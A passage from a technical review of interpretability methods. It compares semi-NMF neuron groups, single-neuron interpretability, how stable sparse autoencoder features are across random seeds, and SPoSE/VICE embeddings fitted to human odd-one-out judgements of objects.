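| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
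| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
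| Shared core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The core raises all seven days by similar amounts. Each day's own neurons raise that day and lower the others, with two small exceptions among 42 entries. Tuesday's neurons mainly suppress the other days, lowering each by at least 2.2 while raising "Tuesday" by only 0.5. If the effects were additive, amplifying the core and Monday's own neurons together would raise "Monday" by 7.8 and "Tuesday" by 4.9.

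This is the clearest causal result in the paper, because the effects differ between groups as their labels predict. The evidence for the core is weaker than for the individual days, because the table includes no other words. The core could be adding the same amount to every logit, which would leave the model's predictions unchanged. It could also promote words like "month" or "yesterday", in which case "day of the week" would be too narrow a label.

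In a broader test, Shafran and colleagues checked whether a merged dimension has the effects of the narrower ones beneath it, using 873 sentences about objects and their parts. They listed the tokens that each narrow dimension promoted most and counted how many were among the 50 that its merged parent promoted most. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated dimensions paired at random.

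They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the MLP and is not an artefact of the factorisation. But the method builds narrow patterns out of broad ones, so a parent resembles its children by construction and should promote some of the same tokens. A fairer baseline would be to merge arbitrary groups of narrow dimensions and measure the same overlap.

### Who wrote and judged the labels

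GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the dimensions and rated the steered text. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones on 50 randomly sampled examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. With so few examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.9. Rank correlation also doesn't show whether the model's ratings are consistently higher than people's.

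The check covers only the last step, in which the judge receives a concept and a text. It doesn't test whether the concept correctly described the dimension, and no person labelled the dimensions independently.

The detection test checks the descriptions only against easy alternatives, because its neutral sentences are about unrelated topics and avoid any word that might activate the concept. A dimension for Monday would probably pass with either "Monday" or "days of the week" as its label, since its pattern includes the shared core and so resembles the activations for any day. Sentences about Tuesday would show which label fits. Sentences about founding a school that avoid "establish" and "implement" would show whether the dimension labelled "implementing / establishing" responds to a meaning or just to a few verbs.

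The instructions to the labeller also favour simple answers. The labeller must give the single most obvious connection between the tokens and may use the surrounding context only if the tokens alone have nothing in common. A dimension for the word "bank" in texts about rivers would tend to get the label "bank".

In later layers, the detection and steering tests use different labels. For detection, GPT-4o-mini describes the inputs on which a dimension is active. For steering in these layers, it describes the tokens that the dimension promotes or suppresses most. This suits the steering test, and all the methods had the same advantage, but a label taken from the promoted tokens already predicts part of the result. A dimension can pass both tests even if no single description is true of both its inputs and its effects.

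### Other starting points and larger ranks

Shafran and colleagues also compared random starting values with starts based on k-means and on the SVD. These are some of the averages for Llama:

| Start | Detection, layer 0 | Detection, layer 18 | Detection, layer 31 | Steering, layer 23 | Iterations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.99 | 2.35 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3,325 |
| SVD | 2.76 | 2.26 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 2,474 |
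| K-means | 2.55 | 2.45 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1,484 |

They conclude that the method is robust to the starting values. This is true of the average quality, which varies little between fits compared with the spread within each fit. But, like Fel and colleagues, they did not match the dimensions of different fits, so we don't know how often the same dimensions reappear. The question is pressing for language models because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds often learn different features.

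The averages also changed fairly little with the share of neurons kept. Raising this share from 1% to 10% reduced the steering score in layer 23 from 0.45 to 0.34 but had mixed effects on detection.

All the benchmarks used fewer than 500 dimensions, and Shafran and colleagues leave to later work whether the method can scale to thousands. At the tested size, a fit mostly describes what distinguishes the tokens in a few hundred sentences. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a blog post about other work on neurons, argues that researchers study networks partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A fit to 200 sentences on 20 chosen concepts does little to serve that purpose.

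### Groups of neurons or single neurons

Factorising neurons into groups makes most sense if single neurons are hard to interpret, and for several years most researchers thought they were. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compared sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

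A low correlation does not show that the neurons are hard to interpret, because each feature could be a group of neurons that each have a clear role. If a feature is the sum of m independent, equally variable neurons, its correlation with each is 1/√m, or about 0.3 for eleven neurons. But the best-matching neurons in Claude also showed almost no resemblance in meaning to the features, which is harder to explain this way.

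In 2026, several studies strengthened the case for interpreting single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing a model's computations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most neurons are understandable if one treats their positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

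On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend to related things as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss of a larger Qwen model by only 2.9%. Predictions from written descriptions of neurons were 95% accurate about whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the alternative was random text, which is an easy contrast, like the neutral sentences in the semi-NMF test. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that really have several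 meanings.

Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron shows why it helps to look at the output. It activates on password cracking and the Gospels, which have little in common, but it outputs the same word in both.

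The weekday neurons fit this view better than one might expect. A core neuron could serve only to promote days, and one of Monday's own neurons only to favour Monday over the other days. Semi-NMF would then show which single-purpose neurons work together, without having to separate mixed meanings inside any of them. Shafran and colleagues prefer to describe neurons as taking part in several concepts, but whether a neuron shared by "Monday" and "Tuesday" takes part in two concepts or in one, "day", depends on how finely one divides concepts.

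A direct comparison of groups with single neurons would involve labelling each neuron in a group and testing whether the group's label predicts anything that the individual labels do not. The semi-NMF benchmarks had no single-neuron baseline. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering with individual neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, though individual neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Groups may therefore have no advantage over single neurons in steering.

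They could still be useful because so many neurons act at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. The number also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons are needed per token to keep the loss of 23 open models from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear label, a reader would need some way to group them.

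## Sparse autoencoders retrained from different random seeds

Researchers who work on sparse autoencoders have matched the dimensions of repeated fits, in one case over 96 runs, a step the semi-NMF benchmarks left out. Their results show how much a set of named features can depend on the random seed.

### A factorisation with more patterns than units

*Archetypal SAE* formulates k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as minimising ‖X − WH‖² under different constraints. In an SAE, a small network must compute the loadings, and only a few of them may be nonzero for each input. In many recent SAEs, the encoder enforces this sparsity without a penalty by keeping the K largest loadings of each input and setting the rest to zero, a design known as TopK.

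When the patterns outnumber the units, they are linearly dependent, so sparsity has to determine the loadings even if the patterns are fixed. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical condition for the loadings to be unique. If every set of 2K patterns is linearly independent, an input has at most one exact description that uses K patterns or fewer. Two different descriptions of this kind would differ in at most 2K loadings, so subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K patterns that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. A layer with d units can have at most d linearly independent patterns, so the condition requires K to be at most d/2.

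This settles the loadings, but two runs must also find the same patterns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both runs must minimise the same objective, the average loss on each sample must approach the loss on the whole distribution, training must approach the minimum, and the minimum must be unique up to the order of the features. More data can help meet the second and third conditions, but it cannot make the minimum unique.

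### Two runs on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. They reported that the two SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

The later conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026), details the design for a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the model's sixth MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every run. They then matched features one-to-one between runs twice, once by the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once by the decoder weights, which are the patterns. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, two runs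 shared 42% of their features.

Best-match scoring gave nearly the same share, so the matching method explains little of the low figure. The cosine similarities also fell into two groups, close counterparts and largely unrelated pairs, so most of the unmatched features were not near misses.

With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ widely in reproducibility, which an average over the dictionary does not show.

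Some features that did not return still had accurate labels. A language model described each feature, then used the description to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. On average, features found in more runs scored higher on this test. But one feature, described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 (chance is 0.5), even though its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

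### Reappearance rates over 96 runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between features directly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, where each token's representation has 768 numbers. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with up to 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. The runs again used the same data in the same order.

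Gerasimov and colleagues used one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a pattern with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature's reappearance rate is this count divided by 95. One-to-one matching gave nearly identical sets of matched features.

The mean rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (at most 4 runs). In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of features in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable. A separate comparison across layers gave 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size. They describe the middle of the distribution as thinly populated, but 38% of features in the first comparison fall between the two thresholds, so the stable and unstable features are the two ends of a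 range.

These two ends differ in several ways:

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

The last two rows cover only features whose descriptions passed a minimum score. Typical unstable features responded to "wr" at the start of a word or to surnames beginning with "Hart". Typical stable ones responded to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations, or to words about peace and calm. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely to have a description that produced no errors on test passages. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from the description alone in 88 of 100 new cases.

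Gerasimov and colleagues then set features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions became. Because unstable features are active less often, they removed four times as many of them as stable features, which by the figures in the table takes away about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable features worsened both measures only slightly, while removing the stable ones worsened them much more. So most of what the SAE captures about GPT-2's behaviour is in features that other runs also find.

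### The same plane, different directions

When an unstable feature is missing from another run, that run may have learned nothing like it, or it may describe the same part of the representation with different features.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane, with midnight at 0°, 8 a.m. at 120° and 4 p.m. at 240°. An SAE has three patterns for this plane and may use two at a time. One run places them at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.

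| Time | Loadings on midnight, 8 a.m., 4 p.m. | Loadings on 4 a.m., noon, 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 a.m. | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 8 a.m. | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Noon | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Both runs reproduce every time of day exactly, including times between the rows, and over the whole day neither run is sparser than the other. Each pattern is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature reappears at a threshold of 0.7. But the two sets of patterns span the same plane, so the subspace is reproducible even though its individual directions are not. "Time of day" therefore describes what the runs share better than "midnight" or "noon" does.

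The clock also shows a weakness of the threshold. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to about 46°, or three hours, so a run with patterns at 2 a.m., 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. would match the first run on all three features. If each run placed its three evenly spaced patterns at random, a feature would reappear about 76% of the time, even though no hour is special. (This is close to the GPT-2 average only by coincidence.) Such accidental matches are rarer when the subspace has more dimensions.

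Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for such accidental matches in Pythia-70M by comparing when the matched features are active. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its match in another run was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar pattern in that run. Stable features therefore usually match the same feature rather than an arbitrary pattern in a crowded region.

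Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern similar to the clock example among the unstable features. The subspace that best captures the unstable patterns of one run captures those of other runs almost as well. However, this subspace is large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable patterns occupy the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable patterns. Even a random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture 60% of an average vector. The result is consistent with many small planes like the clock's, but it doesn't identify any of them.

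To test whether shared subspaces could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known patterns in 32 dimensions, with each input the sum of eight patterns. They placed 80 of the patterns freely and confined the other 20 to one plane. Across seeds, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This is lower than expected, since features spread around the same plane should nearly always match across seeds at a matching threshold of 0.7. Presumably the learned features also mixed in parts of the other 80 patterns. The experiment shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

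### A network with random weights

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features became unstable.

The SAE's constraints alone are therefore not enough to produce the stability seen in the trained GPT-2, which depends on something the model learned. Automatic descriptions were much less useful for distinguishing the trained network from the random one, because the random network's features could also score well. The control doesn't show that GPT-2 uses each stable feature in its computations, and the masking experiment tested stable features only in groups.

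### What stability depends on

#### Dictionary size

Small dictionaries are usually more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences of a model's written reasoning by their function. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained the SAE five times. Across the ten pairs of runs, an average of 93.3% of features (14 of 15) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886. With so few features, the patterns need not be linearly dependent, so this SAE is more like the smaller factorisations in the earlier sections than a typical SAE.

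Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, varied the size within one study. They trained SAEs on the outputs of Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers, and retrained three of them from another seed:

| Features | Active at a time | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

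The share of matched features falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises 38-fold. An even larger number of features in the larger dictionary do not reappear under a different seed. The largest SAE also had twice as many active features, which may explain part of the fall in the share.

Adding features affected stability differently in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 at layer 7 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 8% to 5% and the stable share hardly changed. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%.

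#### Training length

Longer training makes more features stable, up to a point. In Pythia-70M, with 64 active features, Lim and colleagues found that 15% of the features they could classify as stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, so too little training cannot be the only cause of instability.

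An SAE can reconstruct its input well before its features have stabilised. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference, but only 29% of the features in a TopK-type SAE had a strict match. At 5 million tokens, only 2% did. These runs may have started from the same random weights, since two of the three matched pairs given as examples have the same index number in both SAEs. If so, SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree even less.

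#### Active features

Allowing more features to be active at once reduces stability. After training on a billion tokens, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of all features were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256 active, 69% of the features never activated, but only about 16% were stable even among those that activated a minimum number of times. Because the layer has 512 units, 256 is also the largest number of active features for which the independence condition can hold, though they did not test whether this explains the drop in stability.

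The type of sparsity matters too. On GPT-2, SAEs with a penalty on the loadings were far more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed less well:

| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the loadings | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
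| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

#### Crowding

Lim and colleagues also looked for signs of stability in a single run, which would make retraining unnecessary. They measured how crowded each feature was by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves room for rotation, as in the clock. When a random stable feature was compared with a random unstable one, the stable feature was more crowded 82% of the time and activated more often 61% of the time. A combination of six such statistics ranked the stable feature higher 87% of the time. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain concepts important enough for every run to include features for them.

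### Why the percentages are hard to compare

| Study | Model | Features | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
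| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | One-to-one, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 54.5% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | One-to-one, cosine above 0.7 | 93.3% |

The models, layers, training lengths, numbers of active features and rules for counting a feature as reproduced all differ across the results in this table, so it does not show that GPT-2's features are almost twice as reproducible as Pythia-160M's. The rule alone can change the result. If every feature had an independent 80% chance of reappearing in each run, averaging over runs would give 80%, requiring a match in two other runs would give 64%, and requiring a match in all 95 would give practically zero.

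The matching rule can make an even larger difference. For the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of features. Also requiring both cosines to exceed 0.7 reduced this to 2%. One pair that passed only the looser test matched a feature for the word "average" in statistical expressions with one for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

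Some studies report a mean cosine similarity instead of the share of features that match. *Archetypal SAE* reports a mean of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision model, and interprets this as roughly half the concepts recurring and the rest being new. The mean would also be 0.5 if every feature had a match with a cosine of 0.5, as in the clock, and then no feature would pass a threshold of 0.7.

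The three studies of Pythia and GPT-2 in the table also kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues think this makes seeds easier to match, so the figures may be too high for runs that use the data in a different order.

### Remedies and their costs

*Archetypal SAE* limits where the patterns can lie. Every pattern must be a weighted average of actual activations:

H = VX, with V ≥ 0 and every row of V adding up to 1.

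This made SAEs about as stable across seeds as the older factorisation methods. A relaxed version, which lets patterns move slightly away from these averages, reconstructed as well as ordinary SAEs on vision models. But Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from the archetypal method on text.

The constraint also determines which patterns the runs converge on. In the earlier example, the park and the street had responses (2, 1) and (1, 2), so every weighted average of them lies on the line between those two points. An exact fit must then use "park" and "street" as its patterns, and no seed could give "trees" and "buildings". The constraint would not help with the clock, because averages of different times can point in any direction in the plane.

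Wang and colleagues introduced ordered SAEs, which rank features by training the first to reconstruct as much as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. They prove that this recovers the true patterns in order of frequency if an exact sparse description exists and every 2K patterns are independent. Those conditions already make the patterns unique up to order, so the guarantee only fixes the order, which matching features between runs already handles. In practice the ranking might still steer different runs towards the same solution. On artificial data with 100 known patterns, the mean cosine between learned and true patterns was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a plain TopK SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the leading features were more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that orders features only in groups, but average stability over the whole dictionary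 was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Its descriptions scored slightly better (0.850 versus 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that measure the effect of removing a concept's features. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs first, though a modest number was enough.

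During the final training, some of the chosen features drifted towards directions that other runs rarely find. These unstable directions can evidently help with reconstruction, so discarding them all would lose some of that benefit.

### One correct set of features, or several

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. In their view, researchers can divide the same space into categories in different ways and then subdivide those categories. Gerasimov and colleagues cite related geometric work arguing that a concept spread over several dimensions can have several valid sets of patterns. For such a concept, researchers should expect different seeds to give different results, and neither run is wrong.

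Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view, that models build their representations from one set of "atomic" features. They prove that if a suitable sparse description of all inputs exists, and the inputs include every combination of K features in sufficiently varied amounts, then no other description is equally efficient. Any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The theorem requires every set of 2K patterns to be linearly independent by a safe margin. The clock's three patterns violate this because they add up to zero. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a real network looks like the clock.

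A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. With a suitable number of active features, these dictionaries should recover the most common atomic features first and add rarer ones as they grow. This fits the finding that, as dictionaries grow, the share of features matched across seeds falls while the number of matches rises. The theorem also predicts that features should recur when dictionary size or training text changes. About 73% of the features in a Gemini SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while PCA fitted to the same collections shared at most 15% and usually about 1%. These tests used embedding models, so the results may not carry over to the inner layers of a language model.

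Matching features by direction may underestimate how well runs agree. If an "animal" feature is active whenever a "dog" feature is, one run can subtract some of the animal pattern from the dog pattern and adjust the loadings to compensate, much as in the grass and dog example for NMF. Both features stay active on the same inputs, but the dog pattern may no longer match that of another run. Peng and colleagues show that for parent and child features like these, only the sets of inputs that activate them are reproducible. A label that describes when a feature is active could therefore still apply after retraining from a different seed, even if a cosine test finds no match for the feature.

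The evidence favours the atomic view for the stable half of the GPT-2 dictionary, which returns in nearly every run and accounts for most of the reconstruction, but it is weaker for the rest. Unstable features could be rare atoms that need a larger dictionary, as the GPT-2 results suggest, or arbitrary directions in a shared subspace, which a larger dictionary would not make stable. Neither a single run nor a good description of the feature can distinguish these cases with certainty. For a feature that rarely reappears, it makes more sense to look for a label that fits the whole subspace, as "time of day" does for the clock, and to test that label in other runs.

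## Dimensions recovered from human similarity judgements

The data in all the cases so far came from a network or a brain scanner. Psychologists have fitted the same kind of dimensions to people's choices about pictures of objects. They don't record the activity of any units, so their only evidence about the representation is which objects people treat as alike.

### The odd-one-out task

An older way to study how people represent objects is to ask them for properties. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which hundreds of people listed properties of 541 objects, such as "is a tool" or "heavy" for a hammer. Such lists record a property only as present or absent, and people leave out much of what they know. Someone asked about tomatoes, for example, will probably not write that they can be thrown.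 Other studies had people rate objects on a fixed set of properties, but experts had to choose those properties beforehand.

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three photographs without captions and picks the object least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Nobody tells them what kind of similarity to use. The third object provides a context, so different properties matter in different trials. If the objects are a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, a person might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that, unlike numerical similarity ratings, the task also doesn't require participants to use a scale in the same way.

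The objects come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of object that people can easily name. These objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,450,119 usable answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, equal to about 0.14% of the possible triplets. An average pair of objects appeared together only 2.5 times, which is far too few to estimate the pair's similarity directly. But each object appeared in about 2,350 triplets, which is enough data to fit a model that describes every object with a few dozen numbers.

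### The SPoSE model

The model that Zheng and colleagues fitted is called SPoSE, for Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding. ("Embedding" here means the full set of loadings.) Each object i has a row wᵢ of non-negative loadings, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their rows, as in symmetric NMF:

Sᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ

But SPoSE has no similarity matrix to approximate. Instead, it turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities with a function called the softmax. The probability that a person picks i and j as the most similar pair is

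P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

As an invented example, a tomato, a carton of milk and a lipstick have loadings of 1.2, 1.5 and 0 on a "food" dimension and 1.0, 0 and 1.4 on a "red" dimension.

| Most similar pair | Similarity | Exponential | Probability | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 1.8 | 6.05 | 54% | Lipstick |
| Tomato and lipstick | 1.4 | 4.06 | 37% | Milk |
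| Milk and lipstick | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | Tomato |

The model represents context through the effect of the third object on the choice. Replacing the lipstick with a table that has zero loadings on both dimensions raises the probability of pairing the tomato with the milk to 75%, although their similarity is still 1.8.

The size of the loadings matters here, unlike in ordinary NMF. Doubling all of them quadruples the similarities and raises the 54% to 83%, so large loadings represent choices on which people nearly always agree. A property that all objects share equally adds the same amount to all three similarities, so it does not change the probabilities.

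The fit minimises

−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ W subject to W ≥ 0,

where the first sum runs over all the training answers. The second term is Hoyer's penalty on the loadings, here called an L1 penalty. Zheng and colleagues chose λ by testing how well each candidate value predicted the 10% of answers they had held back.

The penalty also determines how many dimensions remain. Suppose two columns of W, X₁ and X₂, differ by a small vector Δ. Replacing both with the single column (X₁ + X₂)/√2 changes the similarity matrix by only ½ΔΔᵀ but reduces the sum of their loadings by 29%. The penalised fit therefore merges the two dimensions unless the answers clearly distinguish them. Merging them would barely reduce a penalty on the squared loadings.

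### The first fit and its repeats

Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and, after the fit, discarded those whose average loading had shrunk below 0.02. This left 49 dimensions. A typical object had nonzero loadings on 14 of them.

To estimate how well any model could predict the answers, the researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets. Always predicting the majority answer would have been right 67.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for SPoSE and 33.3% for guessing. The 67.3% ceiling is probably a little too high, because even if people were evenly divided over a triplet, the most popular of the three answers would get about 43% of 25 votes by chance.

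In a harder test, they chose 48 objects from different categories, refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of them, and used it to predict the similarities between them. The predictions correlated at 0.90 with the similarities from a new set of answers covering every triplet of the 48. The loadings therefore capture something general about how people group these objects.

To test whether the same dimensions reappear, Zheng and colleagues ran the fit 11 more times from different seeds and got between 47 and 50 dimensions each time. On average, 38.75 dimensions matched between two fits with a correlation of at least 0.8, which is about 79% of 49 and far more than expected by chance.

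That leaves about ten dimensions per pair of fits without a match. Some may fall just short of the matching threshold, with a correlation of 0.75, for example. Others may be unmatched because one fit merged two dimensions that the other kept separate. If two dimensions correlate at 0.6 and have equal variance, their merged version correlates at 0.89 with each. One-to-one matching would pair the merged dimension with one of them and count the other as lost, although the merged dimension covers both. Because the total number of dimensions hardly varies, merging could explain many of the losses only if different fits merged different pairs. Some dimensions may also be specific to one local minimum.

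As with sparse autoencoder features, the average reappearance rate could hide large differences between dimensions. If 39 dimensions always returned and ten never did, those 39 labels would not depend on the random seed. If every dimension had an independent 79% chance of returning in each fit, only about four of the 49 would appear in all 11 repeats. Zheng and colleagues don't give a reappearance rate for each dimension, so a named dimension from this fit needs its own check before anyone treats it as a stable part of human judgement.

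### VICE

VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) keeps SPoSE's model of the choice but changes how the loadings are estimated. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who use it to compare networks with people, describe it as an approximate Bayesian method. It returns a normal distribution for each loading instead of the single number SPoSE returns, and the standard deviation shows how uncertain the loading is.

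#### The prior

SPoSE's penalty pushes every positive loading towards zero with the same force, including the large ones that the data support well. VICE instead uses a spike-and-slab prior, a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero:

p(w) = π N(0, σ²spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²slab)

The prior's narrow spike represents loadings that are practically zero, and its wide slab allows large ones. When the two are weighted equally and have standard deviations of 0.25 and 2, the prior pulls a loading of 0.1 towards zero nearly five times as hard as a loading of 1. It can therefore remove weak loadings while shrinking strong ones less.

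#### Fitting and pruning

The exact distribution of the loadings given the answers is too complicated to compute. Variational fitting replaces it with a simpler one, here an independent normal distribution for each loading, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise

E[−Σ log P(chosen pair)] + KL(q‖p),

where q is the simpler distribution and p the prior. At each step, the algorithm draws loadings from q, sets negative draws to zero, and checks how well they predict the answers. The first term rewards good predictions, and the KL divergence keeps q close to the prior.

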